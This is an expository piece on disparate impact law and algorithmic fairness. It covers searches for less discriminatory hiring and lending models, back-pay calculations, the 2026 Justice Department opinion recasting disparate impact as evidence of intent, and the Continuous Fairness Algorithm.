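Suppose two groups have 100 people each, with 60 capable people in one and 40 in the other, and λ is 1. Then U* is 0.8, which in this example corresponds to an accuracy of 90%. An employer whose model is 80% accurate cannot claim that a trade-off between accuracy and parity is mathematically unavoidable. But as Laufer and colleagues acknowledge, the theorem assumes that someone knows in advance who is capable, so it does not show that a developer could find the better model.

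Finding the very best model can also take an impractical amount of computing. The problem is provably NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. But with full information about the population, a fast method can find a model as close to the best as desired. If the law ignores trivial improvements, an employer whose model is close enough to the best has little risk of losing to a plaintiff who uses more computing power to find a slightly better one.

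To test a simple search, they trained 10,000 versions of each type of model, drew up to 100 at a time and picked the one with the smallest disparity on a separate set of data. On census income data, the selected models had gaps in selection rates 0.6 to 4.5 percentage points smaller than the average version. The selected random forests, which combine many decision trees, were also slightly more useful than average, while the selected logistic regression models were slightly less useful. On a much smaller German credit data set, where the gap was already small, they found no statistically significant reduction.

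Even a good-faith search often missed the model with the smallest disparity on new people. The chosen version had the smallest disparity between 30% and 73% of the time on the income data, and less than 2% of the time on the German data. This is a problem for Scherer, King and Mrkonich's (2019) proposal to hold an employer liable only if it had considered and rejected the less discriminatory model. A careful employer that tested 100 models would probably have rejected one that later turned out to have a smaller disparity, while an employer that tested only one could not have rejected any.

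### A duty to search, and when to stop

*Less Discriminatory Algorithms* proposes giving employers an incentive to search for less discriminatory models. An employer would have to show, as part of its business-necessity defence, that it made a reasonable search before using its model. Developers already compare many versions for accuracy, so they could compare disparities with little extra work, whereas a plaintiff would need the model, the training data and substantial expert help. The employer would not have to find the least discriminatory model, but a plaintiff could still win by finding a less discriminatory one that a reasonable search had missed.

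The proposal has some legal support. Several courts have treated the lack of a good alternative as part of what the employer must prove, and under the Uniform Guidelines, employers should look for alternatives when they validate a test. But the 1991 statute puts the burden of showing an alternative on the plaintiff, so courts would have to read the duty into the word "necessity". Doing so would bring American law closer to the EU's necessity test.

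Critics object that a search could go on forever. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, respond with a rule for stopping. The developer keeps retraining until the expected benefit of one more model is worth less than its cost. Nobody knows that benefit exactly, but the results so far put a ceiling on it:

ceiling = u × [1 − ((t − 1)/δ + 1)^(−1/(t − 1))]

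Here u is the smallest gap in selection rates found so far, t is the number of models trained (at least two), and δ is the accepted risk that the ceiling is wrong. If the smallest gap is 10 percentage points and δ is 5%, the expected reduction from training one more model is at most 1.1 points after 61 models and 0.1 points after 1,001. A developer could show this calculation to a court.

In Hays and colleagues' experiments on income, employment and mortgage data, the actual benefit of training another model fell much faster than the ceiling. After about 60 models, each new one reduced the gap by only hundredths of a percentage point. The gap often varied by about 20 points between the best and worst models, while accuracy usually varied by less than five. Training cost about $0.00004 per model. But these were small models trained on samples of 3,000 people, and they expect less variation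 and higher costs with the much larger data sets that lenders use.

The certificate also covers only one way of producing models, so it does not show what would happen if the developer removed a feature or predicted a different outcome. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) recommends comparing different types of model as well as versions of the same type, using mortgage lending as its case study.

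One actual search for a less discriminatory alternative ended in a dispute about accuracy. Upstart, a company that uses machine learning to assess borrowers, agreed with two advocacy groups to let the law firm Relman Colfax monitor its lending model. In 2022 the monitor identified an alternative that would probably have been viable, but Upstart had updated its model before the analysis was finished. Upstart later rejected another alternative because it was less accurate and proposed one of its own, according to Protect Borrowers' *LDF, SBPC, and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report*. The monitor did not validate Upstart's claims about its proposal, and the monitorship ended in 2024 without agreement.

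According to the monitor's final report, quoted in American Banker's *In AI-based lending, is there an accuracy vs. fairness tradeoff?*, a "critical" question is whether an alternative's performance must be "exactly equal" to the original's, regardless of uncertainty. Models A and C in the table show why. Suppose the employer tests both models on 2,000 people, and the models disagree about 200 of them. C is wrong about 106 of the 200 and A about 94, which explains the whole difference in their accuracy. If the models were equally good, luck would typically produce a difference of about 14, so a difference of 12 is no evidence that A is better, but a rule requiring exactly equal performance would still reject C.

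Like the law, lenders' practice is unsettled. Upturn's *The Fair Lending Model* (2026) draws on interviews with 35 people involved in fair lending. It found that lenders generally do some testing for discrimination, but that their searches for less discriminatory models vary widely.

### Back pay and the missing hires

Once an employer has lost a disparate impact case, the size of the disparity affects what it must pay. Title VII allows courts to award back pay, meaning the wages people would have earned without the discrimination, minus what they earned elsewhere. Compensatory and punitive damages are available only for intentional discrimination, so back pay is usually the largest sum in an impact case.

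In a large class, nobody can say which rejected applicants would have got the jobs. A court can instead estimate how many jobs the group lost, work out what they were worth, and divide the total among the people who might have had them. The number of lost jobs is the *shortfall*:

shortfall = number of applicants × (baseline rate − actual selection rate)

Suppose 1,000 people apply from each group, and the employer hires 200 from the first and 120 from the second. At the pooled selection rate of 16% (320 out of 2,000), the second group should have had 160 hires, so the shortfall is 40. At the first group's rate of 20%, it should have had 200, so the shortfall is 80. If each lost job was worth $30,000 after subtracting other earnings, the bill is $1.2 million using the pooled rate and $2.4 million using the first group's rate. Divided equally among the 880 rejected applicants from the second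 group, that is about $1,360 or $2,730 each.

The pooled rate makes more sense if the number of jobs was fixed. The employer had 320 vacancies, and equal rates would have given each group 160 of them. Using the first group's rate assumes the employer would have hired 400 people. That rate would suit a qualifying exam with no limit on how many can pass.

The choice of baseline doubles the bill only because the groups are the same size. In general, the pooled shortfall equals the other shortfall multiplied by the first group's share of all applicants. If the first group makes up 90% of applicants, the pooled shortfall is 90% of the other, and the choice of baseline hardly matters.

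The comparison group can matter much more. In *Hazelwood*, the school district's shortfall of Black teachers was about 47 when measured against the city and county together, but only about 8 when measured against the county alone. The Court used those figures to assess liability, but a court calculating back pay from them would also have to choose between the two comparison groups.

In 2009 a federal judge ruled that New York City's use of two written exams to hire firefighters had an unlawful disparate impact on Black and Hispanic applicants. The court later provided for up to 293 priority hires, based on an estimate of how many more Black and Hispanic firefighters the city would otherwise have appointed. In 2014 the city agreed to pay about $98 million in back pay and benefits.

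The shortfall grows steadily as the impact ratio falls, with no threshold. If the first group's selection rate stays at 20%, an employer with an impact ratio of 0.75 is 25 hires short on the pooled baseline, and one with a ratio of 0.5 is 50 short. The second employer owes twice as much, even if both lost for the same reason.

If the plaintiff won by producing a less discriminatory alternative, that alternative may be a better baseline for the remedy than equal selection rates. Model A selected 180 people from the second group, 60 fewer than equal rates would have selected. Model C would have selected 213. If the employer's only fault was refusing to adopt model C, it is hard to see why it should pay for more than the 33 jobs lost as a result.

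*Less Discriminatory Algorithms* reports that Scherer, King and Mrkonich would let a court order an employer to switch to a better model, but would not award retrospective relief if the employer had not known about that model. Black and colleagues would excuse the employer's ignorance only if it had made a reasonable search. Laufer and colleagues similarly think that the data available before a model went into use are the best guide to whether the developer did something wrong, but that a court deciding which model to use next should also look at what happened afterwards.

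## Disparity as evidence of intent in United States law

For back pay, a disparity counts as a loss that an employer may have to compensate, but on a rival account it is evidence of intent. If an employer rejects nearly everyone from one group and cannot explain why, it may have intended to exclude them. On this account, a larger disparity matters because it is stronger evidence of a hidden motive, and an employer without one has done nothing wrong, however large the disparity.

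The US Justice Department adopted this account of Title VII in June 2026. Its opinion has influenced how federal agencies enforce the law but has not changed the statute.

### How a gap can reveal a motive

In the 1880s, San Francisco required a permit to run a laundry in a wooden building. The city refused permits to about 200 Chinese owners and granted them to all but one of about 80 non-Chinese owners. In *Yick Wo v. Hopkins* (1886), the U.S. Supreme Court could find no reason for this difference except hostility to the Chinese owners' race and nationality.

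Few disparities are large enough to prove intent on their own, so judges also look at the history of a decision and at departures from the usual procedure. In *Village of Arlington Heights* (1977), a constitutional case about a refusal to rezone land for housing, the Court treated unequal effects as a starting point in the search for intent. The hiring statistics in *Hazelwood* served the same purpose.

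How much a gap reveals depends on how often it would appear without any bad motive:

odds of intent after seeing the gap = odds before × (chance of such a gap with intent ÷ chance of such a gap without it)

Suppose that 5% of employers who use a certain kind of test intend to exclude a group. An impact ratio of 0.4 or lower occurs for 60% of those employers and 10% of the innocent ones. Such a ratio then raises the chance of intent from 5% to 24%. But suppose the test predicts job performance, and half of all innocent employers with tests like it also get ratios that low. The same ratio then raises the chance of intent only from 5% to 6%, so it is almost no evidence of intent.

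Statistical significance does not help much in proving intent. A gap of 9.9 standard errors is stronger evidence against chance than a gap of 3.3, but neither shows whether the employer was hostile or used a badly designed test.

### The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion

The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (June 9, 2026) gives the fullest recent statement of this account. The Office, part of the Justice Department, advises the rest of the executive branch on the law. Andrea Lucas, who chairs the EEOC, had asked it whether Title VII's disparate-impact provisions were constitutional as her agency applied them.

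The Office answered that they were not. It accepts impact liability only as a way to "smoke out" intentional discrimination, a phrase from a concurring opinion by Justice Scalia. The Office says an employer should be liable only when the unequal effects of a practice support a "strong inference of intentional discrimination".

The Constitution guarantees equal treatment, not equal results, so a neutral law does not violate it merely by affecting one race more than another. According to the Office, almost every job requirement has an unequal effect on some group, so an employer who fears a lawsuit will watch the racial results and change its decisions to even them out. The Office concludes that the government may not pressure employers to discriminate by race, because it may not order them to do so. The Office's main example is the city of New Haven, which threw out the results of a promotion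 exam and lost in *Ricci*.

The Office relied on the rule of interpretation that if one reading of a law raises serious constitutional problems and another is "fairly possible", lawyers should choose the second. It did not ask for the impact provisions to be struck from the statute.

The "strong inference" standard comes from *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 U.S. Supreme Court decision about electoral districts. Congress had amended section 2 of the Voting Rights Act to cover discriminatory results as well as discriminatory purposes. The Court nevertheless held that the section imposes liability only when the circumstances strongly suggest intentional discrimination. Plaintiffs must also produce an alternative map that would achieve all the state's legitimate aims just as well. Justice Kagan, dissenting with two colleagues, compared the new burden to having to show discriminatory intent.

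On June 2, a week before the opinion, the Court issued an unsigned order in *Allen v. Milligan*. Knappenberger reports that the order blocked a ruling that had stopped Alabama from using its 2023 electoral map, because the lower court had not considered whether the legislators acted in good faith. The Office quotes the order on the need to resolve a "tension" between certain claims and "our colorblind Constitution". The order was about vote-dilution claims under the Voting Rights Act, but the Office replaced those words with "disparate-impact" and "Title VII" in square brackets. Both cases concerned voting, and the Office extended them to employment.

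### Three corrections to Title VII

The Office of Legal Counsel would change each step of an impact case, and it regards all three changes as essential.

To meet the business necessity standard, a practice need only be rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. The Office presumes that background checks, aptitude tests, SAT scores, high school graduation requirements and blind auditions are related to the job. Only a practice with "no plausible job-relatedness" can lead to liability. This position relies largely on *Inclusive Communities* (2015), in which the U.S. Supreme Court said defendants should have leeway to explain the valid interests behind their policies. That was a housing case, and the housing statute does not contain Title VII's phrase "business necessity".

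The plaintiff must prove that the challenged practice caused the disparity, and that outside factors or the employer's other practices did not. Title VII already requires the plaintiff to show that a particular practice "causes a disparate impact", so how much this requirement adds depends on what counts as an outside factor.

The plaintiff must prove that an alternative practice would have less impact, serve the employer equally well and cost no more. If the alternative's cost or effectiveness is "reasonably debatable", the employer wins. The Office reasons that an employer who refuses a fairer practice probably wants the disparity if the practice has no disadvantages, but probably wants to save money if it is more expensive.

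The Office inserts "an equally effective" in brackets before "alternative employment practice" when it sets out the statute's third step. The added words come from *Wards Cove*, not the statute, and Congress undid *Wards Cove* on this point. Inserting them settles the dispute between the strict and lenient readings of that step in the employer's favor.

The Office also insists that white and male applicants can bring disparate-impact claims, which some scholars have denied. It relies on *Ames* (2025), in which the U.S. Supreme Court rejected an extra burden on majority-group plaintiffs in disparate-treatment cases.

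### The missing measure of size

An account that treats disparities as evidence should include a standard for how large a disparity must be to count as strong evidence. The Office of Legal Counsel gives no figure and does not discuss whether a ratio of 0.3 is more suspicious than one of 0.7. It writes that unequal results may be evidence of motive, and that the strength of the inference depends, "among other things", on the employer's rationale. The size of the disparity could be another factor, but the Office does not name it.

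The Office even objects to the Uniform Guidelines' requirement that an employer show that a test's correlation with job performance is strong enough to justify the test's disparate impact. This requirement makes a larger disparity harder to defend and is the closest thing American law has to a sliding scale.

The Office's premise is a reason to consider the size of a disparity. If nearly every practice has some unequal effect, a small disparity is almost no evidence of intent, and an unusually large one is stronger evidence. Strangely, the Office uses the premise to discount disparities in general, without distinguishing unusually large ones.

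The Office probably sees no need to consider the size of the gap because its business-necessity test is weak. In its view, an employer that gives a reasonable business purpose dispels the inference of intent, however large the gap. But a reason can explain only part of a gap. On the harsher of the two tests compared earlier, which had a ratio of 0.40, a real difference in performance explained less than a quarter of the gap. An investigator looking for hidden motives would want to know where the rest came from, and would be more curious about a ratio of 0.40 than one of 0.78. The evidential account could therefore have been graded, with suspicion rising as the unexplained part of the gap grows.

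### Griggs, the 1991 Act and the former officials

*Griggs* is a difficulty for the Office of Legal Counsel because the lower courts found no discriminatory purpose and the company still lost. The Office replies that there was "at least a serious risk" of intentional discrimination, citing the company's segregated jobs and the timing of its new tests. It also calls the trial judge's findings on intent controversial.

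It also reinterprets the fable the Court used in *Griggs*, in which someone offers milk to a stork and a fox in a vessel that only one of them can drink from. The Office points out that whoever offered the milk knew that one animal could not drink it and wanted that result.

The justices wrote that Congress had aimed the statute at "the consequences of employment practices, not simply the motivation". They did not base their decision on suspicion of Duke Power's motives, although many people would suspect those motives after reading that history.

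The Office's test would also have made the plaintiffs' case much harder. The Office presumes that diploma requirements and aptitude tests are job-related. The company's hope of a better workforce was not good enough in 1971, but it is at least a plausible business reason. The plaintiffs might have had to rely on the suspicious history to win.

The text of the 1991 Act is a further problem. It requires a practice that "causes a disparate impact" and does not mention motive. It also treats disparate impact and intentional discrimination as separate wrongs, with different defenses and damages. If an impact claim were just a way to prove intent, it would be odd to deny compensatory and punitive damages to plaintiffs who succeeded. The Office could answer that an impact claim shows only a significant likelihood of intent, and that weaker proof deserves a weaker remedy. This scheme is coherent,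 but there is little sign that Congress had it in mind.

A group of former EEOC officials, including former chairs Charlotte Burrows and Jenny Yang, published a reply on July 1, 2026. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that they call the opinion "legally flawed". They point out that since 1964 Title VII has prohibited practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of job opportunities, which describes an effect. They also object that the Office relies heavily on Justice Scalia's concurrence in *Ricci*, which no other justice joined, and that *Callais* arose from the deliberate use of race in drawing districts.

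The former officials also argue that the Office has no evidence that the usual interpretation pressures employers into race-based decisions. This is a little too strong, since New Haven is one example. But one city does not show that the problem is common, as the constitutional argument requires. An employer worried about impact claims can also adopt a better test, which is what the doctrine is supposed to encourage.

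Their last concern is that the opinion would let employers use AI tools without validating them. They call disparate impact law "one of the few legal guardrails" that make employers check whether automated systems create unjustified barriers.

### A hiring model with an impact ratio of 0.4

Suppose an employer trains a hiring model on past performance records, with no wish to exclude anyone. The model's scores correlate at 0.3 with performance. It selects 300 of 1,000 applicants from the first group and 120 of 1,000 from the second. The plaintiffs propose two other models. One predicts equally well and has an impact ratio of 0.45. The other has a correlation of 0.28 and an impact ratio of 0.70.

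| Step | Effects-based reading | Office of Legal Counsel's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Did the model cause the disparity? | Yes; the gap is 9.9 standard errors | Disputed, if outside factors explain the gap |
| Is the model justified? | Uncertain; depends on the court | Yes; it is helpful |
| Is the model with a ratio of 0.45 a valid alternative? | Perhaps, if the improvement is large enough | Perhaps, if it costs no more |
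| Is the model with a ratio of 0.70 a valid alternative? | Probably, on the lenient reading | No; it predicts less well |

On the effects-based reading, the employer's innocence is irrelevant. It could lose at the second step in a court as strict as the Third Circuit in *Lanning*, or at the third step in a court that accepts an alternative that is slightly less accurate. On the Office's reading, it would almost certainly win unless it rejected the equally accurate model. The second column would be the same if the impact ratio were 0.1.

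The causation step is harder to predict. Perhaps the model gives weight to something that members of the second group lack because they went to worse schools. The employer could argue that the schools caused the disparity, and the plaintiffs would answer that the model turned a difference in schooling into 180 fewer jobs. If the employer's argument is right, Duke Power could have used it too, because its diploma rule excluded Black workers largely as a result of segregated schools that the company did not run.

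Clearing this employer seems correct if the law is meant to detect bad motives, since the employer had none. But a second employer could buy the same model because it knows whom the model will reject. The correlation, the impact ratio and the business reason would be identical, so both employers would pass the Office's three steps unless the second also refused an equally good alternative. For predictive models, then, the test is bad at detecting bad motives, which is the only purpose the Office gives it.

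As the Office would point out, the second employer can still face an ordinary claim of intentional discrimination, with the statistics as one piece of evidence. But the plaintiffs would probably also need an incriminating email or a witness, and impact claims have been valuable partly because such evidence is hard to get.

The Office of Legal Counsel writes that refusing an equally accurate model with a better ratio can support an inference of discrimination. But it also writes that even race-neutral actions are intentional discrimination if their purpose is to alter the racial balance, which seems to cover an employer who adopts the model because of its better ratio. The Office does not explain how to avoid both problems. The employer's safest course might be to find another reason to prefer the model, such as lower running costs.

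The size of the improvement an employer refuses would also be a natural guide to intent. Refusing an equally good model that would raise the ratio from 0.40 to 0.45 is weak evidence of it, since the employer may not want the trouble of switching. An innocent explanation is much harder to find if the model would raise the ratio to 0.80.

### Federal policy from April 2025 to December 2026

The opinion came more than a year into a wider campaign. President Trump signed Executive Order 14281 on April 23, 2025. The order aims to eliminate disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026). According to a Justice Department press release, the order's objection is that the doctrine creates a nearly "insurmountable presumption" of discrimination wherever groups have different outcomes.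 That objection does not depend on the size of the difference, although courts already screen out some differences by requiring statistical significance.

The EEOC gave its staff until the end of September 2025 to close pending charges that rested only on disparate impact. On June 4, 2026, it issued an enforcement plan that formally prioritizes intentional discrimination, the National Law Review reports.

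Other agencies dropped the doctrine from their rules. On December 10, 2025, the Justice Department removed it from its regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers federally funded programs. This was easier than changing Title VII because Congress never wrote impact liability into Title VI. The Education Department rescinded its own impact rule in July 2026, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission followed in August, arguing that such cases exceed its authority, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

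The Uniform Guidelines, which include the four-fifths rule, are still formally in place at the EEOC. Constangy's *The Big Ten*, a law firm's guide to the agency's plans, lists a final rule to rescind the Guidelines and a separate proposal to end the record-keeping that goes with them. Law360 describes the agency as close to withdrawing the Guidelines, but no final rule had appeared by early December 2026.

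The federal government's personnel office, OPM, has already removed references to the Guidelines from its own hiring regulations. According to NT Lakis' *OPM removes uniform guidelines references from federal hiring regulations*, the effective date is July 31, 2026, and the change will probably have little direct effect on private employers. Federal agencies must still use job-related selection procedures.

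The EEOC also withdrew guidance on particular practices. On June 30, 2026, it rescinded its guidance on voluntary affirmative action. On October 28 it voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on arrest and conviction records, with immediate effect. Employers may keep any lawful practices they adopted because of that guidance.

The EEOC (2026) has proposed ending the reports in which larger employers record the race and sex of their workforces. Those reports do not show who applied, so nobody can calculate an impact ratio from them. They can still help identify an employer worth investigating, and a plaintiff without access to an employer's hiring records may have little else to start with.

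### Private lawsuits and state law

None of this repeals section 703(k). Husch Blackwell notes that an opinion from the Office of Legal Counsel does not bind federal courts or override the U.S. Supreme Court, and that private plaintiffs can still sue. Crowell & Moring expects employers to repeat the Office's arguments in court. If a judge accepts them, they will matter much more than they do as advice to an agency.

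*Mobley v. Workday* shows why the difference between the two accounts matters for automated selection. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, sued Workday in 2023, alleging that he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used its screening software and got none of them. In July 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but let his impact claims continue, on the theory that Workday was acting as the employers' agent. If impact claims required strong evidence of intent, a case like this could end before the plaintiff saw any of the company's data.

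In May 2025 the judge allowed Mobley's age claim to proceed provisionally on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Age discrimination has its own federal statute, which the Office of Legal Counsel expressly does not address because the Constitution does not restrict age classifications as strictly as racial ones. A court could therefore adopt the Office's whole opinion on Title VII without having to dismiss the age claim.

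State law also remains in force, and some states are moving in the opposite direction from the federal government. California's rules on automated decision systems in employment took effect on October 1, 2025. They apply the state's discrimination law to these systems and let a court consider whether, and how well, the employer tested for bias. In December 2025, New Jersey adopted detailed disparate impact rules that also cover automated tools and do not require proof of intent.

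A new Colorado law will require employers to report workforce demographics from July 1, 2027, even if the federal government stops asking for them, according to Littler's *EEOC proposes rescind all EEO reporting and recordkeeping requirements*. An employer that hires in several states may therefore have to keep measuring disparities that the EEOC no longer investigates.

The U.S. Supreme Court is now considering a case in which the lack of an adverse disparity defeated a claim of intent in the lower courts. *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* (Balingit, 2026) describes the case, which the Court agreed to hear on October 19, 2026. Parents in Montgomery County, Maryland, argue that the county designed a race-neutral admissions policy for four selective schools to admit fewer Asian American students. The lower courts dismissed the case because Asian American students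 still made up a larger share of admitted students than of applicants.

Suppose that a group makes up 30% of applicants and its share of places falls from 50% to 40% under a new policy. Its share of places still exceeds its share of applicants, but it has lost a fifth of the places it had under the old policy. The Supreme Court will decide whether people who say that a neutral policy targeted them must show disproportionate harm at all. Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* notes that the ruling could also affect employment cases. If the parents win, an employer with a perfect impact ratio could still face a claim of intentional discrimination over how it achieved that ratio.

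## An algorithm that can be set between raw scores and parity

An employer can aim for a particular impact ratio only if it has a way to change the ratio. Zehlike and colleagues built their legal argument around a method for doing this, which they call the Continuous Fairness Algorithm.

The algorithm leaves every score unchanged at θ = 0 and produces statistical parity at θ = 1. It works on finished scores, so a bank can apply it to credit scores bought from another company, without seeing the model or data behind them.

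### Two assumptions about raw scores

The two ends of the scale correspond to two assumptions from a 2016 paper by Friedler and colleagues. That paper distinguishes people's true qualities, which nobody can observe directly, from the data that institutions collect about them. The first assumption, "what you see is what you get", is that the data reflect the true qualities accurately, so the raw scores need no correction. The second, "we're all equal", is that the groups do not differ in the true quality that matters for the decision. Any difference between their scores must then come from discrimination, bad data or some other outside influence, and the institution should remove the difference.

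Values of θ between 0 and 1 remove part of the gap between the groups' average scores. If one group averages 60 points and the other 50, a college that thinks bias accounts for half of the gap can set θ to 0.5, which leaves a gap of 5 points.

A college might set a high θ because it distrusts its scores. It could also believe that the scores are perfectly accurate and still want equal admission rates, because of what unequal rates do to people's later lives. We therefore can't infer a college's reason from θ alone.

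Zehlike and colleagues want the new scores to satisfy both individual fairness and statistical parity. A higher raw score should never lead to a lower new score, and the new scores should stay as useful as possible to the decision maker. These aims conflict when the groups' scores differ. Suppose every member of one group outscores every member of the other. Keeping everyone in order while giving both groups the same distribution would then require giving everybody the same score, which would be useless to the decision maker. The algorithm preserves the order within each group but not between groups.

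### Optimal transport and the barycenter

There are many ways to turn one set of scores into another. Suppose three people have 40, 50 and 60 points, and their new scores have to be 55, 65 and 75. One way is to give each of them 15 more points. Another is to give 75 to the person who had 40 and 55 to the person who had 60, but this reverses their order and changes the scores more. *Optimal transport* is the branch of mathematics that looks for the cheapest way to make such a change. Here the cost of a map T is the average squared change in score:

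C(T) = ∫ |x − T(x)|² dμ(x)

where μ is the distribution of the group's raw scores, x is a raw score and T(x) is the score that replaces it. In the example, adding 15 points to everyone costs 225, and reversing the order costs about 492. The squares make one big change more expensive than several small ones. The paper's reason for using them is that a score quickly loses its value to the decision-maker as it moves away from the truth.

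If each person has a single score, the map that changes scores the least overall keeps everyone's rank within the group. The person at the 90th percentile of the old distribution goes to the 90th percentile of the new one. The problem is harder if each person has several scores, such as one for a test and one for an interview, but Yann Brenier proved in 1987 that exactly one map changes them the least, provided that the raw scores vary continuously. If many people have exactly the same score, this is no longer guaranteed, because they may need different new scores.

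The algorithm also needs a distribution for the groups to move towards. Dwork and colleagues had moved the disadvantaged group's scores to match those of the privileged group. Zehlike and colleagues chose a compromise between the groups, called the *barycenter*. It is the distribution ν that minimises

w₁W²(μ₁, ν) + w₂W²(μ₂, ν) + …

where each w is a group's share of the population and W²(μ, ν) is the cost of the cheapest map from that group's distribution to ν. With a single score, one can find the barycenter by averaging the groups' scores at each percentile. If the 90th percentile is 80 points in one group and 60 in the other, and the groups are equally large, the barycenter has its 90th percentile at 70. If the first group makes up 90% of the applicants, the figure is 78, so people at that percentile lose 2 points in the large group and gain 18 in the small one.

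The setting θ determines how far each person's score moves:

T^θ = (1 − θ)·Id + θT

Id is the map that leaves every score unchanged, and T is the optimal transport map to the barycenter. Someone with 60 points who would have 70 in the barycenter gets 65 at θ = 0.5.

A user can also choose a different θ for each group. If a credit score is biased against Black applicants and men, and especially against Black men, the user can choose a higher θ for Black men than for the other groups. The paper warns that a high θ can hurt a disadvantaged group that does unexpectedly well, because the algorithm pulls the group's raw scores down if they are above the barycenter.

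### What the optimality theorem proves

The paper's main theorem covers only θ = 1. It proves that no other method of giving all the groups the same distribution changes the scores less, measured by the average squared change. The paper defines the decision-maker's utility by this change, so none of those methods preserves more utility. The theorem also proves that none of them has a smaller "individual fairness error", and that when each person has a single score, the algorithm keeps people in the same order within their group.

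Both measures are narrower than their names suggest. Utility means closeness to the raw scores, but a user who sets θ to 1 usually believes the raw scores are biased. If the user is right, moving away from those scores may lose nothing the user values.

The individual fairness error compares people only with members of their own group:

E = Σ wₖ ∬ ½ |(Tₖ(x) − Tₖ(y)) − (x − y)|² dμₖ(x) dμₖ(y)

Here x and y are the raw scores of two members of group k, and the error is zero if the distances between members of a group stay the same. Suppose a college adds 20 points to every score in one group and subtracts 20 from every score in the other. The error is zero, although two people from different groups who had the same raw score are now 40 points apart. Dwork and colleagues' condition forbids this if the raw score is the right measure of similarity. The authors acknowledge that their algorithm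 violates individual fairness between groups, but the quantity in their theorem does not measure the violation.

The paper proves nothing comparable for settings between 0 and 1, although it says that the algorithm maximises utility at every point of the trade-off. Chzhen and Schreuder (2020), in *A minimax framework for quantifying risk-fairness trade-off in regression*, supplied the missing proof. They measure unfairness by the groups' weighted squared distances from their barycenter, and look for the most accurate scores whose unfairness is at most a fraction α of the original. The answer is

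√α × (raw score) + (1 − √α) × (score at parity)

if the raw scores are the best possible predictions. This is the same map as T^θ, with θ = 1 − √α. Unfairness falls to (1 − θ)² of its original level, and the loss of accuracy is θ² of the loss at full parity. Small corrections are therefore cheap: halving the unfairness takes a θ of only 0.29 and costs less than 9% of what full parity would cost.

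This helps anyone who wants a moderate correction, but the unfairness it halves is a squared distance between score distributions, while a court looks at who was selected.

### A college that admits half its applicants

Zehlike and colleagues illustrate the algorithm with an extreme case. A college has two equally large groups of applicants and admits the top half. Raw scores run from 0 to 0.5 in group A and from 0.5 to 1 in group B, so the college would admit all of B and none of A. The barycenter runs from 0.25 to 0.75. Zehlike and colleagues draw bell-shaped distributions, but the arithmetic is simpler if the scores are spread evenly over each range.

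The algorithm adds 0.25θ to every score in A and subtracts 0.25θ from every score in B. By symmetry, the cut-off for the top half stays at 0.5. An applicant from A now needs a raw score of 0.5 − 0.25θ to get in, and an applicant from B needs 0.5 + 0.25θ. Since each range is 0.5 wide, the selection rates are

A: 0.25θ / 0.5 = θ/2

B: 1 − θ/2

and the impact ratio is θ/(2 − θ).

| θ | Raw score needed in A | Raw score needed in B | Selected from A | Selected from B | Impact ratio |
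|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 12.5% | 87.5% | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.625 | 25% | 75% | 0.33 |
| 0.75 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 37.5% | 62.5% | 0.60 |
| 0.89 | 0.28 | 0.72 | 44% | 56% | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 50% | 50% | 1 |

Moving the scores halfway to the barycenter gives a ratio of only 0.33. To reach 0.8, the college needs a θ of about 0.89. The paper correctly says that a user can choose θ to satisfy the four-fifths rule, but the user has to calculate the right value from the applicants' scores, since setting θ to 0.8 does not produce a ratio of 0.8.

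The value of θ needed to reach a four-fifths ratio also depends on how many people the college admits. If it takes only the top 10%, group A gets no places until θ passes 0.8. A θ of 0.89, which was enough when the college admitted half, gives a ratio of about 0.29. The college needs a θ of about 0.98 to reach four-fifths.

The effect is similar with less extreme scores. On the test described earlier, the second group averages half a standard deviation less than the first. If the groups are equally large and the employer fills the same number of places as before, a θ of 0.5 raises the impact ratio from 0.82 to 0.91 with the low pass mark, and from 0.42 to 0.65 when the employer ranks the applicants and takes only the best.

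The setting does exactly control one quantity, the gap in selection rates averaged over every possible cut-off. In *Repairing Regressors for Fair Binary Classification at Any Decision Threshold*, Kwegyir-Aggrey, Cooper and colleagues (2022) studied the same map and proved that this average shrinks in proportion to the setting, so at θ = 0.5 it is half of what it was. But an employer uses one cut-off at a time, and the gap there may not shrink. When the college takes the top 10%, it selects 20% of group B and nobody from group A, both with the raw scores and at θ = 0.5.

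The paper presents this looseness as an advantage over a quota, since a fixed θ gives a group more places in a year when its applicants are stronger. Suppose A's scores run from 0.1 to 0.6 one year, and the college again admits half. At θ = 0.5 the ratio rises from 0.33 to 0.43. At θ = 1, however, the result is the same as with a quota. The algorithm gives both groups the same distribution whatever their raw scores were, so A gets half of the places however strong its applicants are.

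### The experiments

The paper's experiments are several years old and ran on an ordinary laptop. For the first experiment, Zehlike and colleagues invented scores for 100,000 people in six groups of equal size, formed by combining two genders with three ethnicities. The scores were whole numbers from 3 to 88 and roughly followed a bell curve in each group, with averages and spreads that differed between groups. Groups 3, 5 and 6 were at a disadvantage.

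The authors ranked everybody at three settings. They recorded how many people an organisation would have to select, starting from the top, before each disadvantaged group reached 0.8 on what they call the disparity measure.

| Group | θ = 0 | θ = 0.5 | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 53,000 | 46,000 | 5,000 |
| 5 | 64,000 | 60,000 | 27,000 |
| 6 | 95,000 | 93,000 | 91,000 |

Moving the scores halfway made little difference to any group, which fits the arithmetic of the college example, but moving them all the way made a large difference to groups 3 and 5.

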